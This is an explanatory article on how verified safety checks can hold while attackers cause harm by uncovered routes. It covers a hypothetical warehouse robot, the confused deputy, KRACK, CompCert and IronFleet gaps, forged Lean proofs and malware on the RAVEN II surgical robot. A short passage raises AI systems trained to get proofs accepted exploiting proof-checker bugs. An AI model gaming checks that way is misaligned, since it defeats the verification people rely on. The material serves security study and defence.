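# Adversarial specification gaps: safety checks that hold while an attacker keeps unchecked control

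## What does a passed safety check show, and what can it leave out?

Engineers who build robots, industrial controllers and other machines that can hurt people write a specification, which is a precise statement of the conditions the machine has to meet. Verification means showing that the machine satisfies its specification, by mathematical proof, by an exhaustive search through the states it can reach, or by testing. A safety check is anything that establishes a stated condition or enforces it while the machine runs. It can be a test, a proof, a monitor, or an interlock, which is a device that blocks an action until a condition holds.

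In security, a threat model states what the defenders assume an attacker controls and knows, for example that the attacker can send messages on the factory network but cannot open the machine's casing. A specification gap is a harmful effect that such an attacker can cause while every stated condition still holds. The check works correctly in that case, since it confirms a condition that is true, but the condition does not constrain the way the harm comes about. "Adversarial specification gap" is not an established term; researchers have mostly studied the subject as incomplete specification, bypass of a check, or missing mediation.

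Verification checks whether the system satisfies the condition. Whether the condition constrains every route by which the attacker can cause the harm is a separate question. A route is a complete set of steps and circumstances that together produce the dangerous action. Whether every route is covered depends on things that may appear nowhere in the specification, such as ports, networks, update servers and the people who hold the passwords.

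In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder explained why coverage is so hard to establish. A secure system is supposed to prevent all unauthorized use, which they called a negative kind of requirement. To prove that a system meets it, the designers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that concentrating on protection that is logically impossible to defeat may lead to "false confidence in the system as a ...".

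### A robot with a proved speed limit

Take a warehouse robot that can drive at 2.0 m/s. Its navigation software requests a speed, and a small program, the limiter, passes a speed on to the motor driver, the electronics that power the wheels. People work in the same aisles, so a sensor system publishes a "person near" signal, which the limiter reads. The engineers have proved this about the limiter, for every moment t:

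near(t) ⇒ v_out(t) ≤ v_max

Whenever the "person near" signal is true, the limiter's output speed is at most v_max, which the engineers set to 0.5 m/s. Suppose the proof of this limit is flawless and the limiter has no bugs.

What the warehouse wants is a different statement, about people and wheels:

person(t) ⇒ v_wheel(t) ≤ 0.5 m/s

Here person(t) means that somebody really is near the robot, and v_wheel is the speed at which the robot really moves. Getting from the proved statement to the wanted one takes four further facts:

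- person(t) ⇒ near(t). The signal is true whenever a person is in fact near.
- v_max = 0.5 m/s, and stays there.
- v_wheel(t) ≤ v_out(t). The motor driver takes its speed from the limiter and from nowhere else.
- The program running on the robot is the program the engineers verified.

With all four, the argument holds. A nearby person makes the signal true, the true signal limits the output to v_max, v_max is 0.5, and the wheels turn no faster than the output. If any one is missing, the argument fails, even though the proof about the limiter still holds.

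The attacker has a route for each. The robot has a maintenance connection straight to the motor driver, so that a technician can move it when its computer is down, and a speed command sent that way bypasses the limiter. The warehouse manager can change v_max through a network service, and an attacker who takes over that service can raise it to 2.0. The proved inequality still holds, because it is stated in terms of v_max, not 0.5. The "person near" signal travels over a network the attacker can write to. The proved condition restricts the speed only when that signal is true, so a forged "false" removes the restriction. Finally, a firmware update can replace the limiter with a program about which nobody has proved anything, even though the theorem remains true of the old one.

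In each case, the robot moves past a person at up to four times the intended speed, and so with up to sixteen times the kinetic energy. Years of uneventful operation would not reveal any of this. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that improper access paths in flawed protection systems go unnoticed because normal use does not usually include attempts to use them.

In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) reserve "bypass" for a chain of causes that avoids the checking boundary altogether. Only the maintenance connection fits that definition. The other three routes are what they call improperly mediated execution, where the chain runs through the boundary after somebody has compromised, disabled or misconfigured it, or has fed it inputs outside its specified conditions. The two kinds need separate repairs, since removing the maintenance port does not prevent forged signals,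 and the port stays open even if the signals are signed. Closing one route can also make another more important. Writing 0.5 into the limiter's code, in place of an adjustable setting, closes the v_max route but makes the firmware route matter more, because changing the number now means changing the program.

Proving the statement about people and wheels would be better, but it is a much larger job. A proof about wheels needs a model of the motor driver and everything that can communicate with it, and a proof about people needs a model of the sensors. Those models rest on further facts that the proof takes as given. Covering more of the system is real progress, but the proof still has a boundary, and whether anyone can show that nothing lies beyond it is a hard question.

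### What the proof is about

*Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) defines a proof as a mechanized, logically sound deductive argument that establishes one or more properties of a formal model of a system, rather than of the deployed system. Claims about deployed systems are inductive. They rest on observation, so unlike a sound deduction, they can be overturned by a new observation. The paper's example is rowhammer, an attack that alters memory cells without writing to them. Formal models of software tend to assume that only a write to a cell can change that cell, so a rowhammer attack can compromise a verified system even though the theorem about the model remains true.

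They also separate three meanings of "secure": a system withstood the attacks actually carried out over some period, it can withstand all possible attacks, or it can withstand attackers with specified powers of computation and observation. Security proofs concern the specified attackers, but the general public tends to think they cover all possible attacks. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot counted over 8,300 pages on Google that mentioned seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free". The second result for "seL4 proofs" was a page explaining why the proofs don't guarantee this.

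Murray and van Oorschot's three categories of proof assumptions are useful for the robot. Environmental assumptions are those that operators can make true by how they configure the system, such as "nobody connects to the maintenance port while the robot is working". Expectations about the attacker concern things the operators can't control. Domain hypotheses include the assumption that hardware performs as its makers specify. Murray and van Oorschot keep the attacker in a separate category partly because of a moral hazard, since a team can complete a difficult proof by assuming a weaker attacker. If the team assumes that the attacker cannot write to the sensor network, the safety file will omit the forged-signal route even though that route still exists in the warehouse.

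A proof is still useful. Murray and van Oorschot quote Gerwin Klein, who told a lay audience in 2009 that the seL4 proof takes 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation" and leaves the assumptions as the place to attack. Similarly, with a proof of the limiter, reviewers don't need to search it for a flaw that breaks the speed condition and can spend their time on ports and networks. This saves little time if the limiter is only ten lines of code.

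Checks that fall short of proof also depend on assumptions, usually more of them. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail, supports a claim of safety only if we assume that the software will never reach a state in use that it did not reach during the fuzzing. Murray and van Oorschot consider the probability of this vanishingly small for any non-trivial program. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, describes a similar limit for "tiger teams", which tried to break into systems to test them. A successful break-in reveals a flaw, but the system's security remains unknown if the team fails. The report adds that no tiger-team effort known at the time had failed.

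### Permission and authority

A review of who is allowed to command a machine can miss people who are able to make it act. The standard example is an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells it as "a nearly true story". Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, in a directory named SYSX. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write files in that directory. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file named BILL.

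A user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and requested to open the file for writing. The operating system checked that the compiler had a license for that directory and opened the file. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

The user never wrote to a file directly, and the compiler never exceeded its license. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the license, and could not indicate which one a particular request relied on. He therefore calls it a confused deputy. The obvious patches do not work well. Refusing any output file in SYSX could have blocked users with legitimate access to that directory, and refusing only the name BILL would have left other sensitive files unprotected. Tymshare instead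 added a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

Hardy's preferred solution goes back to Dennis and Van Horn, whose 1966 paper *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* introduced the term "capability", according to Levy's *Early Capability Architectures*. In their design, each computation runs inside a "sphere of protection" defined by a list of capabilities. Each entry in the list points to one object, such as a segment of memory, and records whether the computation may read, write or execute it. A program uses an object by giving the position of the object's entry in the list. A compiler on such a system would hold a capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler, and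 the compiler would have no file name to look up under the wrong authority.

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes permission from authority. Permission is what the access rules allow a party to do directly. Authority is what a party can cause to happen, directly or through other components. In their example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text. Bob therefore has authority to read the file. This authority comes partly from the arrangement of permissions (Alice may read the file and may talk to Bob) and partly from Alice's behavior, which a list of permissions does not record. "Authority" in this sense implies no right or approval. Wu and colleagues use the word in much the same way, for a power that changes which outcomes are reachable, legitimate or not.

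Ordinary systems give programs far more authority than their jobs require. In Unix, the command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two file names to a copying program, which needs all of the user's authority over files because it must be able to open any file the user might name. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same effect, but the user's command shell opens the two files first and gives `cat` the open files, which are all it needs. Miller and Shapiro point out that a solitaire game on the common operating systems of the day could search its player's email for anything worth selling without breaking any rules. They blame the whole way of thinking about access, because "each operating system is functioning as specified".

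Since authority depends on behavior, it is harder to calculate than permission. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, sets out the options for a policy under which Bob must never gain access to Carol. Checking whether Bob has permission now is trivial. Predicting which permissions Bob will eventually acquire is intractable, because it depends on what other programs do. Miller marks both analyses "unsafe", since either can come out clean while Bob reaches Carol through somebody else. The quantity that matters is Bob's eventual authority, EA, which is also intractable. What one can do is compute a larger set that is certain to contain it:

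EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

TA is based only on the connections between parties and assumes every program is hostile. BA also accounts for how some programs behave. Both sets contain EA, so if Bob's access to Carol is missing from either one, it is missing from EA too. A clean result is therefore trustworthy, but both sets can produce false alarms. TA is easy to compute, but Miller favors BA because TA rejects many harmless arrangements.

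Several researchers have since formalized these ideas. Murray and Lowe, in *Authority Analysis for Least Privilege Environments*, observe that conventional access-control analyses detect the permissions a subject can acquire but miss the effects it can cause indirectly. They offer an automated technique that analyzes causation. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, propose formal definitions for the concepts that Miller had defined informally. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, prove that access-control systems and capability systems are fundamentally different, and formally define what it means for a program to be free of confused-deputy attacks.

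A permissions review of the robot would identify the limiter and the maintenance connection as the components allowed to send speeds to the motor driver. It would miss the network service, whose only permission is to write one number, v_max. But the service has authority over the robot's speed, because the navigation software routinely requests high speeds and the limiter passes on whatever v_max allows. Whoever controls v_max can therefore have the robot drive past a person at 2.0 m/s. The limiter is like Tymshare's compiler in that it has legitimate access to something dangerous and uses it based on a value someone else supplied. Working out who holds this kind of authority, alone or in combination, requires separate methods.

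### Complete mediation

One remedy is complete mediation, the requirement that every access or command pass through the check. Anderson's report to the Air Force contains an early and strict version of it. The panel behind the report worried about malicious users with legitimate accounts, who could write programs to attack the machine. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorized references. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

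The verified limiter meets the size requirement but fails the other two, because a firmware update can replace it and the maintenance connection bypasses it. Proving more theorems about the limiter's code would not fix either problem.

Anderson describes a real failure of this kind in the HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, however, user programs had to call the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS III could be counted as part of the checking mechanism, but Anderson points out that the mechanism would then contain between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. Any program for which the check is suspended becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the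 same standards, and by that principle the laptop a technician plugs into the maintenance port is part of the robot's safety system.

Saltzer and Schroeder gave complete mediation its name and its usual wording: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They say the principle covers initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. Designers like to leave themselves a way in during the phases outside normal operation, and two of the four routes on the robot, the maintenance connection and the firmware update, belong to those phases. The principle also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request.

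They also show that one check can require others. Their simplest protected computer has a register holding two numbers, the lowest memory address a program may use and the size of the area that starts there. Hardware checks every memory reference against those numbers. If any program could load any value into the register, there would be no protection, so only a program running with the processor's "privileged" bit on can load it. A user's program can turn on that bit only through an operation that hands control to the supervisor in the same step. The design therefore has one mechanism to protect the memory, another to protect the register and a third to protect the bit. The robot's v_max setting corresponds to the numbers in the register, and its engineers verified the comparison without asking who could change the setting.

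Saltzer and Schroeder state the general problem by asking whether there is any way that a user, O'Hara, could access file X. To answer this, one checks whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara may change the specification of who has access, then whether O'Hara may change who may change that specification, and so on. For v_max, the chain might run from the manager's account to the administrator who can grant the same right to other accounts, then to whoever can reset the administrator's password.

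Even complete mediation is not enough on its own, because a system can check every access and still check the wrong property. The Tymshare operating system checked the compiler's permission to open the billing file, found it in order and allowed the write. Mediation also doesn't guarantee that the inputs to the check are true. A forged "person near" signal defeats the limiter even if every speed command passes through it. Anderson acknowledges that the reference monitor depends on reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware, and provides none of them.

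### Neighboring kinds of failure

Systems also fail in other ways, which need different remedies. A coding error is a failure to satisfy the specification. If the limiter passed on the larger of two speeds instead of the smaller, the proof would fail and the engineers would find out. Tymshare's compiler looks like a case of this, but Hardy insists that the code for the debugging output was correct when it was written, before the name SYSX existed. The code became wrong when the staff gave the compiler its license, although the code itself had not changed. To foresee this, somebody would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. One can call the failure a bug in the compiler, since it could have checked more, or a configuration mistake. "Missing condition" describes it best, because the failure came from combining the code with the license, and nobody had stated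 a requirement for that combination.

When an assumption about hardware is false, the software does what its designers intended while the machine underneath does something they had ruled out. Rowhammer is a clear example, but a leak found in seL4 is harder to classify. The paper on the kernel's information-flow proof, which was meant to show that separate partitions of the system could not pass information to each other, warned that if the kernel failed to clear some processor state it never read itself, the proof might still hold despite an obvious leak. Murray and van Oorschot recount that within a month of that warning being written, Anna Lyons found such a leak on the processor platform used for the verification. The processor had not malfunctioned, but the model of it lacked one piece of state, which the kernel did not clear when switching between partitions. The flaw was equally a false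 belief about what the hardware contained and a missing requirement to clear everything that another partition could read.

The distinction between a specification gap and a false assumption depends partly on what the engineers write down. Suppose they add "the motor driver takes commands only from the limiter" to their proof as an assumption. The maintenance connection then changes from a specification gap to a false assumption, even though the robot hasn't changed. Writing the assumption down is useful because somebody can then check it. It also matters who can fix the problem, since the warehouse can remove a port but can't redesign a processor.

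The last related problem is a requirement that doesn't reflect what anyone wanted. In the talk *Spec bugs*, Hollander (2025), the founder of a company that tests autonomous vehicles, mentions a military targeting device programmed to reset its GPS coordinates after a battery change. Soldiers who used it called a fatal air strike on themselves. The device met its requirement, but the requirement was dangerous, even without an attacker. Hollander calls both such cases and missing requirements "spec bugs", and defines a spec bug as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". He includes Spectre, an attack that exploits the way processors execute instructions ahead of time, while Murray and van Oorschot treat it as a problem of inaccurate hardware models.

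In another of Hollander's examples, a delivery robot that was standing still blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the sidewalk. He says that probably nobody had thought a robot doing nothing could be unsafe. No attacker was involved, but if someone could stop the robot at will, by stepping in front of it or sending it a stop command, the same oversight would become a specification gap, because that person could choose where and when it blocked the way. The warehouse limiter is vulnerable to the same attack, because an output speed of zero satisfies its proved condition even when the robot is parked across a fire exit.

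## How can software be proved correct and still be attacked?

Proofs about real software can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, but they have the same parts as the proof about the limiter: a model of the program, a specification, and assumptions about everything outside the model. CompCert, a compiler for the C language that Xavier Leroy started, is a convenient example because its main theorem is short. In 2016 Kang, Kim and colleagues, in *Lightweight Verification of Separate Compilation*, gave it roughly as

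compile(s) = t ⇒ Behav(t) ⊆ Behav(s)

Under the correctness theorem for the C compiler CompCert, the assembly program it produces can do only what the rules of C allow the source program to do. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, add the condition that the source program runs without undefined behavior, C's term for operations to which the language gives no meaning, such as writing past the end of an array. The theorem therefore remains true even if an attacker exploits such a flaw in a compiled program. It also holds for a program written to send its users' passwords to strangers, which will still send them after compilation.

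An attacker can still exploit software that has been proved correct if the specification permits a harmful effect, an assumption is false, or the model omits something the attacker can use, as with rowhammer. seL4's guide to its proofs warns that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

Reports of "bugs in verified software" mix specification gaps with ordinary mistakes in code that nobody verified. One way to separate them is to ask whether the attack would still work if every component did exactly what its written specification and the proof's assumptions require. If so, the specification has a gap, and if not, some component outside the proof did not behave as required.

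### Conditions that nobody stated

The clearest gap is in Wi-Fi. When a phone joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point. This 4-way handshake confirms that both know a shared secret and gives them a fresh session key. A separate protocol then encrypts the data with that key. In 2005 researchers proved that the handshake keeps the session key private and confirms the identity of both sides. Vanhoef, who discovered the 2017 KRACK attack, explains in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that it violates neither property.

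The encryption protocol gives each packet a number, called a nonce, and is secure only if no nonce repeats under the same key. The phone installs the session key after the third handshake message, and installing a key resets the count. Because radio messages get lost, the access point resends the third message if it receives no reply, and the phone then installs the same key again. An attacker between the phone and the access point can hold back the reply to cause a reset. The phone then encrypts new packets with nonces it has already used, and the attacker can decrypt some of those packets. The attacker can also forge packets under two of the three encryption protocols that Vanhoef examined.

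The handshake proofs did not model when a phone should install a key, so they did not require it to install each key only once. Researchers had also proved that the most widely used encryption protocol was secure as long as nonces never repeat. Neither proof showed that the handshake would keep nonces from repeating.

Windows and iOS resisted this version of the attack because they violated the Wi-Fi standard by refusing a repeated third message, though both were still vulnerable to a variant against a related handshake. Devices that followed the standard were vulnerable, so implementing the same specification more carefully would not have helped. On Android 6.0 and some Linux systems, a repeated third message also caused the device to install an all-zero key. That was an ordinary implementation bug, although it was apparently prompted by a remark in the standard about clearing the key from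 memory.

Vendors patched their devices, but for some time nobody had a formal argument that the patches worked. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, published in 2020, presented the first model detailed enough to show KRACK. Earlier models had treated encryption as perfect, while this one lets the attacker exploit a reused nonce. The researchers found that the attack appears when they leave out the countermeasures, and they proved that the keys stay secret when certain countermeasures are in place. The model had to cover several mechanisms together from a standard more than three thousand pages long.

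CompCert's gap arose because its theorem was simplified to cover only a self-contained program in a single file. Programmers usually split a C program into several files, compile them separately and link the results, which CompCert 2.4 supported. Its value analysis works out in advance what values a program's variables can hold, so that later stages can simplify the code. This analysis relied on an assumption about constants declared in one file and defined in another, which is valid only if the compiler sees the whole program. In one test, a file sets x to 1 and then writes 0 through a pointer defined in a second file. The pointer points to x, so x + x should be 0, but the compiled program printed 2.

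The missing condition was that linking separately compiled files preserves the meaning of the linked source. Kang and colleagues fixed the bug and proved the condition in less than two person-months, and their changes made the proof 2 to 3 percent longer. CompCert's official proof has covered separate compilation since version 2.7, released in June 2016. Kang and colleagues presented the fault as a compiler bug. An attacker would have needed control of at least one source file to exploit it, perhaps by supplying a library.

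They also found a bug that affected single-file programs. CompCert's proof relied on a false axiom, a statement accepted without proof, about the compiler's internal helper functions. A program that defined a function with the same name as one of the helpers printed 3 instead of 5. This error did violate the specification, but the proof failed to rule it out.

The information-flow theorem for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, covers storage channels, in which one partition of the system learns something from data that another has affected. It excludes timing channels, in which a program learns something from how long an operation takes. seL4's developers disclosed this gap in advance. According to seL4's guide, users must deal with timing channels empirically. Böhme (2024) writes in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* that Spectre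 violated the kernel's confidentiality guarantee, because a processor that runs ahead along a secret-dependent branch leaves small timing differences from which an attacker can infer the secret. Spectre did violate confidentiality as the owner of a secret would understand it, but it does not contradict the theorem, which makes no claim about timing.

A kernel that satisfies every proved condition can therefore still leak. This specification gap is known, but it is hard to close because engineers cannot directly check that execution time does not depend on secrets. They need more concrete requirements, and Böhme mentions two candidates: the processor never runs ahead along secret-dependent branches, and the number of times it finds data in its fast cache memory does not depend on secrets. These address Spectre and a related attack, Meltdown, but processors have other optimizations that depend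 on the data, future processors will have more, and an attacker needs only one that the requirements do not cover.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues exposed a gap in the verification of IronFleet, which keeps copies of a service on several servers in agreement. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, so IronFleet's code recognizes duplicates and carries out each request only once. The researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. A bank built on the altered version could make the same transfer twice.

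IronFleet's developers confirmed that the specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once. They said they had known this and did not consider it part of linearizability, the property they had proved. They added a comment to the source code to make this clear. The published version of IronFleet did remove duplicate requests, so attackers could not exploit the gap, but a later programmer could have removed that protection without any warning from the verifier.

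### Mistakes in the code around the proof

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs across IronFleet and two other verified systems, Verdi and Chapar. Only two were in specifications: the missing IronFleet requirement and a check in a Chapar example that could never fail because it repeated a condition the program had just tested. Three were in the verification tools, and two of those could make an incorrect program pass. The other eleven were in or around the shim layer, the code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk.

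An attacker could have used some of these bugs. Verdi's shim separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not check for them in a client's text, so a client could hide extra commands inside a permitted one. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but it sent updates between servers by a method that can drop or duplicate packets, so a duplicated packet could make a server overwrite new data with old. In both systems, the attack fails if the surrounding code does what the proof assumed. Nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang.

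One of the eleven bugs is harder to classify. When a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server crashed while assembling the missing entries for it. The function that crashed came from verified code, and it called itself once per entry until it ran out of memory, which the proof had not modeled. Fonseca and colleagues count this among the shim bugs, but the function was correct by its specification, which set no limit on memory use.

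The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no errors in the protocols that the teams had verified. Those protocols are notoriously difficult, and the researchers found many protocol errors when they reviewed known bugs in mature, unverified systems. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the difference in errors between their verified and unverified parts is sharp. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs.

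*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test with a similar result. Ten AI agents had written and verified the compression program lean-zip in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. That theorem concerns files the compressor produced, but an attacker can send any file. The investigator removed the proofs and documentation so that an AI agent would not know the code was verified, then set the agent to attack it. The agent ran 105,823,818 fuzzing tests over about 19 hours.

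The investigation found no memory faults in the verified code and two bugs elsewhere. The archive parser, which had no theorems about it, used the size listed in a file without checking it, so a tiny file that listed an enormous size could crash the program. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every Lean program depends. When a program requested an extremely large block of memory, the size calculation overflowed and the runtime reserved a tiny block, so the program could then write past its end. The investigator calls the parser bug a missing specification, which is fair because nobody had written one. But it is also a common programming mistake, and the standard unzip program handles the same file without trouble.

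Cryptographic libraries have had more serious problems. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries made by Cryspen (called CE Labs in later versions of the paper). Nine were in unverified code. One of them caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another, in hpke-rs, was a message counter that returned to zero after reaching its maximum, so the library reused nonces. KRACK also causes nonce reuse, but in hpke-rs the requirement was well known and the code around the cryptography failed to meet it.

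In the company's reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) does not dispute that such bugs occur. He compares libcrux with HACL*, an older verified library used in Firefox and Linux. HACL* has 245,000 lines of verified source and 1,800 lines of unverified C support code. In nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications, while users more commonly found bugs in the unverified C. Bhargavan gives no total, so one can't calculate a rate, but the unverified code evidently produced more bugs than its small size would suggest.

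### Unchecked proofs and faulty checkers

The other four vulnerabilities in Kobeissi's count were in specifications and proofs. Bhargavan had written that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, and Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) then reported three. Symbolic Software is Kobeissi's company and later released a competitor to hpke-rs, so it has an interest in the outcome. However, it published the exact lines of code, so anyone can check them.

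One error concerns ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. A step in the standard divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number, which requires adding half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing. The specification instead added 1,664, the constant from a neighboring function. With d = 1, an input of zero should give 0, but the specification gives 832. The program that people run had the right formula, so an attacker could not exploit this error.

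The proof should have failed if anyone had run it, because the program and its specification compute different functions. But the build settings made the checker accept that module without checking it. The same kind of setting hid a false statement in another proof, that numbers from 0 to 4,095 fit in a single bit. Bhargavan wrote that all the code must pass verification before the developers merge any change. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated process that turned on checking for the slow modules, one of which contained the false statement. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but also found that the two projects differed greatly in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

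Nobody had completed the proof in these cases, so there was no theorem and they are not quite specification gaps. The practical effect on users is similar, though, because the project's documentation listed the module with the false statement as fully verified.

A completed proof also depends on the program that checks it. In July 2026 a repository appeared with a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, is false. Lean's kernel, which checks every proof, accepted it and reported no unproved assumptions. An independently written checker accepted it too. The forged proof exploited a bug in the kernel. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) used the same bug to prove that 0 = 1. Lean's developers had a fix in their nightly builds within days, but in September *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) described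 another bug, which affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

How much this matters depends on who writes the proofs. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof checker behind CompCert. They were not very worried, because CompCert's designers have no wish to deceive the checker, and somebody is highly unlikely to exploit such a bug by accident in a way that survives inspection and testing. That argument is reasonable for an honest team checking its own work, but it fails when the proof comes from a stranger or from an AI system trained to get proofs accepted. The July forgery required the attacker's code to run inside Lean while Lean built the project, which can happen when a project imports somebody else's library. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, commented that "this is going to keep happening", because AI systems are very good at exploiting kernel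 bugs.

Developers can reduce the risk by using several checkers, although the July forgery passed two. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that build verified programs to check the answers of untrusted solvers. The project builds two checkers for each format, so that an error in one shows up as a disagreement. The two use different proof tools, which limits shared errors in the proofs but does little about shared errors in the specifications. Human and independent reviewers found real defects in the specifications, and even in the published standards behind them. The paper concludes that "adequacy cannot be proved" and calls specifications the remaining risk.

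### What a proof adds

Verification is still worthwhile despite these limits. According to seL4's *What the Proof Implies*, the proof of the kernel's code rules out several kinds of errors if its assumptions hold, including buffer overflows, memory leaks, and uses of pointers that lead nowhere or to the wrong kind of data. Attackers have relied on buffer overflows for decades. When researchers tested C compilers with randomly generated programs in 2011, they found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimization stages.

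Among the accounts Murray and van Oorschot give of what a proof is worth is Klein's, that once a system is proved correct, the place to look for flaws is the proof's assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues' study of distributed systems supports this view. Most of the bugs they found were in a few hundred lines of interface code, a tiny fraction of what was assumed correct in the proofs. They built a toolkit to test that code, the specifications and the verification tools, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

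On another view, attempting a proof is a disciplined way to explore a system, and is useful even if nobody finishes it. After Anna Lyons found the leak in seL4, the team set out to prove a confidentiality property over a model of the whole instruction set, mainly to find out whether the kernel failed to clear any other processor state. A manual search might have been enough, but the proof gave the team more confidence that they had missed nothing in the model. Cryspen similarly found KyberSlash through its verification work, a timing leak in several other implementations of the scheme on which ML-KEM is based.

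Murray and van Oorschot also think researchers have neglected the drawbacks of proofs. To complete a proof, a team may change the program or restrict how people can use it. Ideally these would be the same changes that stop real attacks, but nobody knows how to measure how far the two sets overlap. seL4's information-flow theorem, for example, requires users to disable the mechanism that lets devices interrupt a program. This makes sense for strict isolation, but it is a severe restriction for a user who only needs programs kept out of each other's memory. The seL4 team also introduced a new scheduler so that it could prove the absence of storage channels, and noted that the scheduler might create timing channels, which the proof does not cover.

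They leave open how much a proof is worth if one of its assumptions is false. Logically, the guarantee no longer holds, but they expect a large verification effort to keep some of its value. The lean-zip test offers slight support for this. The lean-zip proofs assumed a correct runtime, and the runtime had a serious memory bug, yet more than 100 million attempts to break the verified code itself produced no memory fault.

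## Where have robots and industrial controllers been moved by a route their checks did not cover?

Researchers have found unchecked routes in real robots and vehicles, similar to the one in the invented example of the warehouse robot with the proved speed limit. Most of the evidence comes from attacks they ran on their own machines or in simulators, but in 2017 attackers reprogrammed the safety controllers of a working petrochemical plant.

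### Commands changed after the check

RAVEN II is an open-source robot for research on remote surgery. Software on its control computer translates a surgeon's movements at a console into motor commands every millisecond. The computer sends these commands over USB to interface boards, which pass them to the motor controllers. In 2016, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues described in *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* how malware on the control computer made the robot's arms jump.

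Before sending a command, the robot's control software compared it with fixed limits meant to keep the motors and joints in a safe range. The software also sent a regular "I'm alive" signal to a separate safety processor. If a command exceeded a limit, the software stopped the signal and the safety processor triggered an emergency stop. The brakes engaged whenever the surgeon's foot left the pedal, and a physical button could stop the robot at any time.

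The malware altered commands after the software had compared them with the limits and before they reached the interface boards. The boards did not verify the commands they received, so they passed the altered ones to the motors. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, because the system checks a value at one moment and uses it later, when it may have changed. If c is the command the software checked and c′ is the command the motors received, the software established that c was within the limits. The safety of the arm also depended on

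c′ = c

and nothing enforced that. The boards could have compared c′ with the limits themselves. They could also have required a cryptographic signature on each command, but this would help only if the malware could not get at the signing key on the same computer.

Alemzadeh and colleagues assumed the attacker already had access to the control computer, for instance through stolen credentials or an unpatched flaw. An ordinary user account was enough, and the attacker did not need the robot's source code. The malware acted only while the pedal was down, because the brakes hold the arms when it is up.

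The team tried the attack in a simulator first, to avoid damaging the robot. On the real machine, the altered commands could move the arms a few millimeters within a few milliseconds. The software and hardware then went into emergency stop, and in a few cases the jump broke cables on the robot. On surgeons' advice, the team treated any jump of more than 1 millimeter within one or two milliseconds as unsafe. The tests involved no patients, so the risk of torn or perforated tissue is inferred from accident reports to the US Food and Drug Administration in which unexpected instrument movements injured people. Malware that caused an emergency stop in every session would also make the robot useless to a hospital.

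Many alterations had no effect. The robot's control loop corrects position errors on every cycle, so small errors did nothing unless they lasted more than 64 milliseconds. Larger errors took effect sooner, and some that lasted only 2 to 16 milliseconds caused a jump that the robot's checks missed.

The same software check had worked against an earlier attack, in which Bonaci and colleagues altered packets on the network between the surgeon's console and a RAVEN II. The resulting commands still had to pass the check, so the software detected the excessive motor commands and stopped the robot before it could do harm. The check did not cover attacks on commands between the check and the motors.

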